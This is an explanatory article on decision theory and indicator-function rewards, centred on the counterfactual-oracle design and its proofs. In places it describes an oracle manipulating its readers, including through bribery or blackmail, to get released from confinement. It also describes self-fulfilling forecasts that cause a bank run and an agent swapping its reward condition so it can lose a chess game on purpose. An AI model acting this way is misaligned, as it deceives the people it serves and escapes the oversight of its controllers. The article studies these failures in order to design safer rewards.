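# Conditional expected utility and indicator-function reward for AI agents

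## Expected utility, events and question-answering AI

Conditional expected utility is the average utility of an act over the worlds in which a chosen event occurs, weighted by each world's probability given that event. Worlds outside the event don't affect the comparison between acts. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, formalized conditional bets and conditional preferences between the 1930s and the 1950s. AI safety research uses the same idea to design rewards for an artificial agent, which receives its reward if a chosen event occurs and zero if it does not. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes the best-known case, a question-answering AI that receives a score only when its answer stays hidden from people. The aim is a system that gains nothing by influencing its readers.

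Understanding why such a reward rule might work, and where it might fail, requires some decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain.

### Worlds, events and probabilities

A possible world is one complete way for things to turn out. If all that matters is how two coins land, there are four possible worlds: HH, HT, TH and TT. An event is a set of worlds. For example, the event that the first coin lands heads is the set containing HH and HT.

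Each world has a probability, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of all the worlds add up to 1. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in it. With two fair coins, each of the four worlds has probability 1/4, so the first coin lands heads with probability 1/2. The mathematics is the same whether we read these numbers as physical chances or as somebody's degrees of belief. To predict what an AI agent will do, we use the probabilities in the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong.

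The conditional probability of one event given another is the probability that both occur divided by the probability of the event being conditioned on. For example, both coins land heads with probability 1/4 and at least one does with probability 3/4, so the probability that both land heads given that at least one does is 1/3. Conditioning removes TT, the world where the condition fails, and rescales the probabilities of the other three worlds so that they add up to 1. The conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero.

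### Utility, expected utility and policies

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the chooser's standards. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 in any weather, because the walker stays dry but is encumbered. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. The expected utility is 5 for carrying the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 for leaving it, so according to expected utility theory the walker should carry it.

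The scale for utility is partly arbitrary, like the scale for temperature. Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, never changes an ordinary choice. If every utility in the example is doubled and increased by 3, the two acts score 13 and 11 instead of 5 and 4, and carrying the umbrella is still the better choice. Other changes can alter the choice even when they leave the outcomes in the same order. If the values are 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and free, leaving the umbrella scores 4.4 and carrying it scores 4. Getting wet is now less bad relative to the other outcomes, which is a real difference in preference. Adding a constant is harmless only because the agent receives it in every world, whatever it does. Rewards that the agent receives only in some worlds can break that condition.

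An agent that acts on information needs a policy, a rule that fixes what it does for each thing it might observe. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) allows the rule to be random, so that a policy assigns probabilities to decisions given the information available. Suppose the walker can look at the sky first. It is cloudy half the time, and the probability of rain is 0.9 under a cloudy sky and 0.3 under a clear one, which keeps the overall chance at 0.6. The policy "carry the umbrella if it is cloudy, leave it if it is clear" yields an expected utility of 5 on cloudy days and 0.7 × 10 = 7 on clear ones. Its average is 6, compared with 5 for always carrying the umbrella and 4 for never carrying it.

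The designers of an AI system usually supply a reward, a number that the training process or the environment gives the system, and analysts treat this reward as the system's utility. This is partly a fiction. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, point out that a system may receive no reward at all after training, since its parameters no longer change. It may still behave as if it were maximising its training reward, and in that case treating the reward as its utility predicts its behaviour well.

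### The indicator function

The indicator function of an event E, written I_E, equals 1 in every world where E occurs and 0 in every other world. Its average over all worlds is the probability of E. Here it is used to multiply a payoff, which leaves the payoff unchanged in worlds where E occurs and sets it to zero in the rest.

Return to the two coins, let E be the event that the first lands heads, and consider two bets.

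| | HH | HT | TH | TT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Bet B | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| I_E | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| I_E × Bet A | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| I_E × Bet B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Bet B is twice as good as bet A on the full table, but all of its advantage lies in the two worlds where the first coin lands tails. Once the indicator sets the utilities in those worlds to zero, bet A is better. Replacing each 9 with 9,000 would not change the last row. This is interesting for AI design because, if a system could gain utility by doing something dangerous in some worlds, setting the indicator to zero in those worlds would remove the gain.

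In the coin example, neither bet affects how the coins land. But when a forecaster has an audience, the forecast can affect the outcome, because people may act on it.

### Oracles and the answers that come true

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system whose only actions are answers to questions. Oracles are attractive because they seem much easier to contain and keep safe than systems that can send money, run programs or move machinery, and people could still ask them about medicine, markets or the climate. But as Armstrong and O'Rourke observe, even a perfectly sealed oracle affects the world, because people read its answers and act on them.

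Whether this matters depends on how the system earns its reward. Much of machine learning uses examples with fixed correct answers, such as photograph labels that were set before the system guessed and that no guess can change. But if a system is asked about next week's share price and people trade on its answer before the price is known, the answer can affect the price. The system can then be right either by predicting what was going to happen anyway or by giving an answer that makes itself true. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give the example of a trusted system that predicts a share will be worthless in a week. The company then collapses, and the system receives full reward.

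Sociologists described self-fulfilling predictions long before question-answering AI existed. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) gave the example of a fictional bank, the Last National, which is solvent and flourishing until a rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queues alarm more depositors, and the bank fails within two days. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

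A modern bank run shows how a scoring system can reward this kind of forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers look at the figure before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is p, the actual probability becomes

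q = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts (10%, 60% and 90%) are exactly right once published; the paper's term for them is fixed points. Now give the AI a common sort of score, a penalty equal to the squared distance between its forecast and what happens, where a run counts as 1 and no run as 0. The expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which one can rearrange as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

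The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second measures how unpredictable the run is. It is largest when q is one half and shrinks to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. A forecaster without influence cannot change the second term, so it does best by reporting q honestly, which brings the first term to zero. An oracle with readers can reduce both terms, because it can also move q toward 0 or 1 by influencing what its readers do.

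Suppose that with no forecast in circulation the chance of a run would be 10%. The expected penalties are then as follows.

| Forecast | Chance of a run if people read it | Expected penalty if people read it | Expected penalty if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 | 0.340 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.730 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 | 0.900 |

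When people read the forecast, the penalty is lowest at 100%. By announcing that a run is certain, the oracle turns a bank that was probably safe into one that is almost sure to fail. Its penalty is 40% lower than for a forecast of 10%, which would have been accurate and left the bank probably safe. The 100% forecast is slightly too high, since the true chance is then 94.6%, but the gain in predictability outweighs the small loss in accuracy. The oracle needs no malice or interest in banks to prefer this forecast.

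The curve is a toy example that assumes readers trust their newspaper a great deal. If the forecast had less influence on them, the distortion would be smaller but would not disappear. If each percentage point in the forecast moved the chance of a run by only a tenth of a point, a forecast of 5% would receive the lowest penalty, but the true chance would then be 9.5%. This distortion would reassure depositors instead of alarming them, but the published figure would still be only slightly more than half the true chance.

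These examples violate the assumption that a forecaster cannot influence the predicted event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace this assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy on how to pay forecasters, which stated it explicitly. They also stress the reverse case, in which a forecast makes itself false: a prediction of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads. Scores based on what happens also handle this case poorly. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the point about warnings. People who ask an oracle to name future dangers hope to prevent them, so the most useful answers are ones that fail to come true, and an oracle rewarded for correct predictions loses reward by giving them.

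Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, an oracle of arbitrarily high intelligence. They suppose that at least one answer it could give would eventually lead people to release it from confinement, whether through trickery, bribery, blackmail or something subtler, and that release brings the highest reward available. An oracle that maximises reward would then give that answer to any question. How realistic this is depends on how persuadable people are and how capable such systems become. Armstrong and O'Rourke set both questions aside because a design that is safe under these assumptions should be safe under milder ones. As in the bank run example, the answer changes the world and the reward depends on the changed world.

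The problem is to find a reward that depends on an answer's accuracy and not on how the answer affects its readers. Switching the oracle off before anyone sees its answer, and giving it no reward, would remove its motive to manipulate, but also its motive to answer well, since true and false answers would get the same reward. Scoring every answer without showing it to anyone would restore the motive for accuracy, but then nobody would learn anything from the oracle.

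Armstrong and O'Rourke propose scoring the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time people read the answer and the oracle gets a score of zero. Occasionally, at random, the answer stays hidden and an automatic system scores it against events. In the bank example, only the last column of the table then affects the oracle's score, and the honest forecast of 10% has the lowest penalty in that column.

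## A reward that counts only when the answer is erased

Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a system a counterfactual oracle. They divide its work into episodes. In the simplest version, an episode covers one question and runs as follows.

1. People ask about a quantity F whose value will later become known, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers with a number, o.
3. A random device determines whether the erasure event E occurs. The probability of erasure is small.
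4. If E occurs, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the true value f to arrive from a source that the designers chose beforehand, and gives the oracle a score S(f, o). The episode then ends.
5. If E does not occur, the oracle receives zero and shuts down immediately. Only then do people read the answer.

The reward is therefore R' = I_E R, where R is the score and I_E is the indicator function of erasure. Erasure here means that the answer never reaches a person. The word is a little misleading, since the answer survives inside the scoring system.

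Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe the same procedure as a biased coin flip that puts the system into one of two modes. Neither mode gives the system both a motive and the means to influence events. In read mode, the answer can change the world, but the reward is fixed at zero. In reward mode, the reward depends on the world (they use 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one), but the answer can't change the world because nobody reads it.

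In the worst case, some answer would persuade people to release the oracle. If that answer stays hidden, it persuades nobody, and the scoring system treats it as a forecast, probably a bad one. If people read it, they may well release the oracle, but its episode has already ended with a reward of zero. The design removes the oracle's reason to choose such an answer, but the answer can still do damage if people read it.

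### Proper scoring rules

The score R has to make the oracle report what it actually expects, and many natural scores fail to do this. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated the price of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A statistician knew and reported the true expected price each day, an optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had the smallest average absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. The statistician had the smallest average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Absolute error favours low forecasts here because its expected value is smallest at the median, which in this simulation is less than half the mean.

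A proper scoring rule for the mean is a score S(F, o) whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a recipe for making one. Take any differentiable function g that is strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upward everywhere, and let

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o),

where g′ is the slope of g. To see why this works, let m be the forecaster's expected value of F. Since F appears in the formula only once, and only multiplied by something the forecaster already knows, the expected score is

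g(o) + (m − o) g′(o).

This is the tangent line to g at o, evaluated at m. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point of contact, so the expected score equals g(m) if the forecaster reports o = m and is lower otherwise.

For example, g(o) = o² gives the score 2Fo − o². If the expected value of F is 6, an honest report of 6 has an expected score of 36, while reports of 5 and 8 have expected scores of 35 and 32. The loss is the square of the distance between the report and the honest answer. The familiar score −(F − o)² equals this score minus F². The forecaster can't affect F² in an ordinary forecasting problem, so both scores have the same best answer.

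Other choices of g penalize errors differently but have the same best answer. Leonard Savage proved a converse in 1971, which Gneiting restates. Under mild smoothness conditions, every score that is proper for the mean has this form, apart from a term that depends only on the outcome. So a designer who wants the oracle's expected value must choose a score from this family.

Forecasters can also report a full probability distribution instead of a single number. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if the forecaster does better by reporting the distribution the observation comes from than by reporting any other. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, has this property. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, it is the negative of the cross-entropy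 loss used to train large language models, so proper scores are already standard in AI. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent statistical work uses the opposite sign, treating these scores as penalties to minimise.

### Where the unerased worlds drop out

The counterfactual oracle receives I_E S(F, o). Its expected reward for giving the answer o is a sum over the two cases:

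P(E | o) × E(S(F, o) | E, o) + P(not E | o) × 0.

An E before a bracket means "expected value of", and an E after the bar means the erasure event. All probabilities are the oracle's own, given what it knows when it answers.

The second term covers every world in which people read the answer. It is zero whatever o is, so it can't make one answer better than another. The oracle may correctly predict that a certain forecast would start a bank run or get the oracle released, but this prediction affects only the factor that the formula multiplies by zero.

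Two further steps simplify the first term. A random device controls erasure, so P(E | o) is the same number p for every answer. And nobody reads an erased answer, so the expected value of F in erased worlds doesn't depend on the answer either. We can write it as m = E(F | E). With the score S_g, the expected reward is now

p × [g(o) + (m − o) g′(o)].

The expression in brackets is the height of a tangent line again, so the best answer is

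o = E(F | E),

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. The probability of erasure only scales the result. Whether p is one half or one in a thousand, the best answer is the same, as long as p is not zero.

A more general result in statistics gives the same answer. Gneiting shows that multiplying a squared-error score by a weight w changes the best forecast from the ordinary mean of F to the weighted mean E(wF)/E(w). Gneiting's weights depend on the outcome, but the calculation also works when the weight depends on a separate event. With w = I_E, the weighted mean is E(I_E F)/P(E), which is the conditional expectation E(F | E).

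The weighted mean also shows why the erasures should be random. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) studied what happens when people judge forecasters only on extreme events, such as financial crashes. It simulated a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. The extremist's mean squared error was far higher over all cases, at 6.96 against 0.67, but lower among the largest 5% of outcomes, at 1.61 against 2.12. Scoring every other case as zero, instead of leaving it out, produces the same ranking.

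An oracle would face the same problem if its erasures were related to what it was forecasting. Suppose power cuts caused the erasures and mostly happened during storms. If asked for tomorrow's electricity price, the oracle would report the price expected in a storm. That answer would maximize its expected reward but mislead readers on calm days. If a random device unconnected to the electricity market caused the erasures instead, the erased days would be a fair sample of all days, except that nobody reads the forecast on them.

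### The premises of the argument

The derivation depends on five premises.

The first is that the answer doesn't affect whether erasure occurs. This let us replace P(E | o) with a fixed number. If some answers made erasure more likely than others, the oracle would be maximising a probability multiplied by a score, and it might give up some accuracy to change the probability. The choice between otherwise equivalent scores would also matter. Under −(F − o)², the best possible result of an erasure is zero, so the oracle would have an incentive to prevent erasures if it could. Under 2Fo − o², an honest answer has an expected score of m², so the oracle would usually have an incentive to make erasure more likely.

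The second premise is that, when erasure occurs, the answer doesn't affect F. Secrecy is meant to guarantee this, but it has to last until the true value is known. The premise can also fail indirectly if the operators respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle and reading its answer. The first oracle's best answer then describes a world in which people have read a forecast, which is why Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again.

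Third, the reward outside E has to be the same for every answer, though it needn't be zero. If the oracle received 7 whenever people read its answer, this would add 7(1 − p) to the expected reward of every answer and leave their ranking unchanged. Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads the answer protects this premise, because otherwise it could later earn rewards that depended on how readers reacted.

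The derivation also treats the score as pure arithmetic, but in practice a machine has to compute it from a data feed. The fourth premise is therefore that no answer can corrupt the machine or the data. If an answer could, the oracle's reward for it would be whatever the corrupted machine produced.

The last premise is that the oracle cares only about its reward in the current episode. Armstrong spells out what this involves in *Contest*, a 2019 forum post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. The oracle gets its reward by the end of the episode, nobody asks it anything else before then, and it doesn't care how later episodes go. If it did, it could use an answer that people read to bring about easier questions in the future. Worlds where the answer isn't erased would then matter to it again, even though it got no reward in them at the time.

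Designers can decide when to give a reward, but they can be less sure what a trained system will optimise for. Commenters on a 2019 post by Wei Dai discussed a simple learning rule that illustrates this. After each episode, the rule leaves the network unchanged if it succeeded and completely scrambles it if it failed. Each update uses only the result of the latest episode, yet the networks that survive for long are those whose behaviour also leads to success in later episodes. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, has no obvious mechanism of this kind, and one participant said that most common algorithms at least roughly optimise reward within each episode. Others thought that training might still produce a network that optimises for later episodes, if such networks were simpler or easier to find.

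### An experiment with 26 fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small simulation. They trained a neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, numbered from 1 to 26. The network had a single hidden layer of 128 units, and its only input was which company the question was about. If nobody saw the forecast, company i made a profit of b = 26 − i, so profits ran from 25 down to 0. If the forecast o became public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became

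0.7b + 0.6o.

The network learned only from erased episodes. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, so it had learned to forecast b. Its error did not fall to zero in the episodes where the public saw the forecast.

For the company whose profit would be 6 if nobody saw a forecast, the trained network forecasts 6. If the forecast becomes public, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. The following table compares this forecast with some alternatives, using the reward −(F − o)² and an illustrative erasure probability of 1%.

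| Forecast | Profit if people read it | Squared error if people read it | Squared error if erased | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 17.64 | 36 | −0.36 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 4 | −0.04 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 20.25 | −0.2025 |

The expected reward is −0.01 times the error in the erased case, so the errors in the third column don't affect it. An oracle rewarded for public forecasts would choose 10.5, a forecast that comes true because it is published. The counterfactual oracle chooses 6, even though that forecast would be wrong whenever people read it.

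We can also calculate the remaining error. Once the network forecasts b for every company, a public forecast leads to a profit of 1.3b, so the error is 0.3b and the squared error is 0.09b². The average of b² over the whole numbers from 0 to 25 is 212.5, so if questions about all the companies are equally common, the average squared error settles at 0.09 × 212.5, or about 19.1. More training can't reduce it. Most of it comes from the more profitable companies, since the error grows with b. The forecast is exactly right for the company with b = 0 and too low by 7.5 for the one with b = 25.

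The experiment illustrates the derivation more than it tests it, because the simulation guaranteed that erasures were independent of the forecasts, that the scorer worked, and that a forecast had no effect on profits in erased episodes. No answer could get the network released, and a small network of this kind does not plan. The simulation does show that training can succeed completely while the published forecasts stay wrong. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to questions that assume no one will read the answer, because that assumption is false once someone does.

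### Erased episodes as training episodes

This setup can be described in more familiar terms as supervised learning, which is training on examples with known correct answers, or labels. Dai's post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, argues that "erasure" just means that an episode has been selected for training. The label is the true value of F, and the system keeps learning while it is in use. The one unusual requirement is that the oracle must not influence the label, so its answer stays in a protected system until it is scored, although people can freely look at the question.

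The selection comes after the oracle has answered. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explains why this matters in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers usually collect training data first and deploy the system afterwards, and the two sets of cases may differ. A system can do well in training because of an accidental pattern that doesn't hold later. If instead any case may become a training case, and the learner can't predict which ones will, there can be no noticeable difference between the two sets. A learner that behaves well on the training cases must then behave well on the rest. Christiano thinks this is more caution than most applications need, and doubts that researchers would ever have to select cases with a cryptographically secure random number generator.

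This guarantee covers the questions and the answers, but not what happens after people read the answers. In the company simulation, the network gives the same forecasts in both kinds of episode, as Christiano's argument implies, but its average squared error is zero in one kind and about 19.1 in the other. The guarantee is also statistical. If an oracle gave a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 episodes and 1% of episodes were erased, then a million episodes would contain about 100 dangerous answers, of which about one would be erased and people would read the other 99.

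Dai adds that continuing to learn doesn't make a system safe while it is learning. When the world changes, the oracle may perform very badly until it has adjusted, and people will be reading most of its answers in the meantime.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) pursue the same aim without random erasures. They propose training a predictor on a fixed dataset, so that the effects of its published answers never feed back into training as a reward. They cite an earlier proposal for "counterfactual disconnection" as an inspiration, but they hope to prevent the system from developing preferences about outcomes, rather than contain a system that already has them.

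### The cost of rare erasure

Every erasure deprives people of an answer, so they will want erasures to be rare. But the oracle learns only from erased episodes. Producing 500 training examples takes about 50,000 questions if 1% of episodes are erased, and about 500,000 if 0.1% are. For questions about share prices in three months, each example also takes three months to arrive.

A branch of learning theory called label-efficient prediction measures this kind of cost. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, studied a forecaster who makes a long series of predictions but finds out the true value only on request, and can't ask very often. The usual measure of performance is regret, which is how much worse the forecaster does in total than the best of K available experts. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019)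 proves that over T rounds with n observed outcomes, every strategy can face sequences on which its expected regret is at least

0.36 T √(α log(K − 1) / n),

where α reflects how much the experts' losses vary. Dividing by T gives the regret per round, which then depends on n but not on T. In other words, rounds without feedback don't help, however many there are, and halving this minimum regret takes four times as many observed outcomes. The bound describes the hardest sequences, and an oracle facing a stable pattern, like the fixed profits of the 26 companies, can learn much faster. The oracle's situation is also slightly different because chance, not the forecaster, selects the rounds with feedback.

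*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version that loses no answers, because erasures occur only in the world model that the system uses for planning. The system works out which answer would score best if nobody read it, and people then read every answer. However, the result depends on how well the model describes a world without readers, and there are no actual erasures to check it against.

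Real erasures also have to produce a meaningful label, which limits the questions people can ask. "Will this medical treatment work?" is a useful question only if doctors try the treatment when the answer is erased. If they don't, there is no result to score, and the oracle has no incentive to answer accurately. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the scoring of erased answers limits how good the answers people read can be.

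A commitment made in advance can sometimes supply the missing label. In *Contest*, Armstrong imagines a funder with a million AI safety projects to choose from. The funder promises that, if the answer is erased, it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare their results. The funder can then ask the oracle which team would most consistently outperform the others. The oracle never has to forecast the effects of its own recommendation, but the funder must be willing to fund two random teams for a year whenever an answer is erased.

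### Several questions at once

Asking several questions in the same episode makes better use of each erasure. If the questions concern the quantities F₁ to Fₘ and the oracle's answers are o₁ to oₘ, the reward is

I_E × [S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ)].

Each answer appears in only one term, and in erased worlds no answer affects any of the quantities. The oracle therefore maximises the sum by maximising each term separately, which it does by reporting E(F | E) for every quantity. A single erasure then yields m training examples instead of one. If no erasure occurs, the oracle shuts down at once, and people can immediately start another with new questions.

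The oracle can also choose part of the question. Suppose people want to know which candidate is most likely to win an election, and with what probability. The oracle names a candidate x and a probability o, and its reward is I_E × S_g(I_x, o), where I_x equals 1 if x wins and 0 otherwise. Whichever candidate it names, its best choice of o is that candidate's probability of winning given erasure. Its expected score in an erased episode is then g of that probability, so if g is increasing, the oracle does best by naming the candidate most likely to win given erasure.

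Choosing a score takes more care here than it did for a single fixed quantity. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With g(o) = o², the expected scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and the oracle names the favourite. With −(F − o)², they are −0.25, −0.21 and −0.16, and the oracle names the candidate least likely to win, because that result is the easiest to predict. The two scores differ only by the term F², which was harmless when the oracle couldn't affect F but changes its answer now that it chooses which F to forecast.

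## When the indicator reward and conditional expected utility agree

The oracle's expected reward was a product of two factors, the probability of erasure and the expected score given erasure. The first factor was the same for every answer, so only the second affected the oracle's choice. The expected value of an indicator reward splits this way for any event and any set of available acts, but the probability of the event can differ between acts.

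### The product identity

Let U be a utility function, E an event and a an act. P(E; a) is the probability that E occurs if the agent takes act a. E[U; a] is the expected value of U if it takes that act, and E[U | E; a] is the expected value of U over only the worlds in which E occurs. (An E directly before a square bracket means "expected value of", as before.) The identity is

E[I_E U; a] = P(E; a) × E[U | E; a].

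To derive it, we write the left side as a sum over possible worlds, where each world w contributes its probability P(w; a), times the indicator, times its utility U(w). The indicator is zero outside E, so the sum reduces to the total of P(w; a) U(w) over the worlds in E. We then divide each probability by P(E; a) and multiply the whole sum by P(E; a) to compensate. The ratio P(w; a)/P(E; a) is the conditional probability of w given E, so the result is P(E; a) times the expected utility given E.

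For example, suppose that E contains two worlds, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3 and utilities 8 and 4. The expected indicator reward is 0.1 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 2. The probability of E is 0.4. Given E, the two worlds have probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, so the conditional expected utility is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5. Multiplying this by the probability of E gives 0.4 × 5 = 2, which equals the expected indicator reward.

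The derivation divides by P(E; a), so P(E; a) must be positive. If an act makes E impossible, its expected indicator reward is zero but its conditional expected utility is undefined.

Now compare two acts, a and b, that both leave E with the same positive probability p. Their expected indicator rewards differ by

p × (E[U | E; a] − E[U | E; b]).

Since p is positive, this difference has the same sign as the difference in conditional expected utility, so the two objectives rank the acts in the same order. This holds for any utility function, including one too complicated for its designers to understand. If the acts give E different probabilities, whether the rankings agree depends on the utilities.

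### Unriggable events

An agent that acts many times could change the probability of E at any step. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define a class of events whose probability the agent can't change. They model an interaction that lasts a fixed number of turns. A history lists everything the agent has observed and done so far, and a full history covers all the turns. The reward is a single number attached to a full history.

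The indicator variable I_X gives each full history the probability that event X happened in it. This probability is usually 0 or 1, but it can be in between for events that the agent never finds out about. For example, if a fair coin lands where the agent can't see it, the indicator for heads is 1/2 in every history.

Write I_X^π(h) for the expected value of this indicator after history h, if the agent follows policy π from then on. The event X is unriggable if

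I_X^π(h) = I_X^π′(h)

for every history h and every pair of policies π and π′. In words, nothing the agent could do from any point onward would change the probability of X.

The probability may still change as the agent learns. The probability of heads is 1/2 before a coin toss, and it becomes 0 or 1 once the agent sees the coin. But the agent can't expect new evidence to raise or lower the probability on average. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) applies the same definition to agents that are still learning what their reward is, and notes that the expected reward function is then a martingale. This means that the average of the agent's possible next estimates equals its present estimate, whatever it does next.

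The probabilities in the definition must be the agent's own. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent's model of the world is correct, and add that if it isn't, the designers must apply the method to the agent's model rather than the true one. A tamper-proof random device is therefore not enough if the agent mistakenly believes it can bias the device.

An agent can also exploit an unriggable event without changing its probability, by changing which worlds the event occurs in. Armstrong and colleagues give an example with chess. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two possible rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward has a probability of 1/2 with or without the swap. But losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the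 swap and then loses.

The same thing can happen with an indicator reward. Suppose U is 10 if a coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, and the agent can decide before the toss whether E will mean heads or tails. P(E) is 1/2 in both cases. If the agent chooses heads, its expected indicator reward is 5 and its conditional expected utility is 10. If it chooses tails, they are 1 and 2. The two objectives agree, as the identity implies, and an agent maximising either would manipulate E by choosing heads. To exclude such cases, Armstrong and colleagues define a stronger property, "uninfluenceable", which roughly means that facts about the environment determine whether E occurs and the agent can only learn those facts. A random erasure has this property if the device that triggers it takes no input from the oracle.

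### Acting as if an event were impossible

The product identity leads to a result about belief, which is Theorem 13 in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper. Let Z be an unriggable event, such as people reading an oracle's answer, and let R be a reward. The theorem compares two agents. One maximises R but treats Z as impossible. The other has correct beliefs and maximises

R′ = c I_Z + (1 − I_Z) R,

where c is any constant. It receives c if Z happens and R if it doesn't. The theorem states that the two agents behave in the same way. The proof takes three steps.

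1. The first agent discards every history in which Z happens and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Call its expected reward from a policy V. By the product identity, V is the expected value of (1 − I_Z)R divided by the probability that Z doesn't happen.
2. The second agent keeps all the histories. Its expected reward is c × P(Z) from those in which Z happens, plus P(not Z) × V from the others.
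3. Since Z is unriggable, P(Z) and P(not Z) are the same for every policy. The second agent's expected reward is therefore V multiplied by a fixed positive number, plus a fixed number. Neither change affects which policy is best.

Suppose Z has a probability of 0.99, and two policies have expected rewards of 3 and 5 if Z doesn't happen. With c = 0, the second agent's expected rewards are 0.03 and 0.05. With c = 100, they are 99.03 and 99.05. The second policy is ahead by 0.02 for any value of c. The counterfactual oracle is the case where c = 0 and Z is the event that no erasure occurs.

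The same argument works after any history that leaves some chance that Z won't happen. Once the agent has seen Z happen, the first step divides by zero, so the theorem no longer applies. The second agent will then receive c whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this "effective disbelief" and illustrate it with a bet on a coin. An agent that was certain of tails would bet on tails at any odds. An agent that knew the coin was fair, but received a fixed reward whenever it landed heads, would do the same, because losing the bet would not reduce its reward. It would still give heads a probability of 1/2 and would not be surprised to see it.

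The agent's beliefs stay accurate because only its reward has changed. It learns from observations as usual and can predict what will happen in worlds that don't affect its reward. *Utility vs Probability*, a forum post about controlling AI systems, gives a reason to prefer this to actually deceiving the agent: false beliefs are dangerous and may not last.

*Utility vs Probability* generalizes effective disbelief. Suppose an agent can't affect an event X, which has a probability of 1/2, and one action is better than another by 3 if X happens and worse by 4 if it doesn't. The first action has an expected disadvantage of 0.5. If we double all utilities in the worlds where X happens, it has an expected advantage of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. If we instead double the odds of X from 1:1 to 2:1, its expected advantage is 2/3. Either way, the agent now prefers the first action. An indicator reward takes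 this to the extreme by multiplying the utilities outside the event by zero, which has the same effect as reducing the odds of those worlds to zero.

Changing probabilities can't always reproduce the effect of changing the utility function. A commenter on the post points out that if a new utility function reverses the agent's preference between two actions within a single world, no change in that world's probability can have the same effect, unless the probability was already zero.

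Economists face a related problem when they try to infer people's beliefs from their choices. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes a woman deciding whether to insure against her husband failing to recover from an illness. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovery, but money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Her odds of 1 to 9, multiplied by 81, become 9 to 1, so an economist who assumed that money was worth the same to her in both cases would conclude that she put his chances at 90%. The mistake wouldn't affect predictions of which insurance she buys, but it would matter to an employer who wanted to know whether the husband was likely to return to work.

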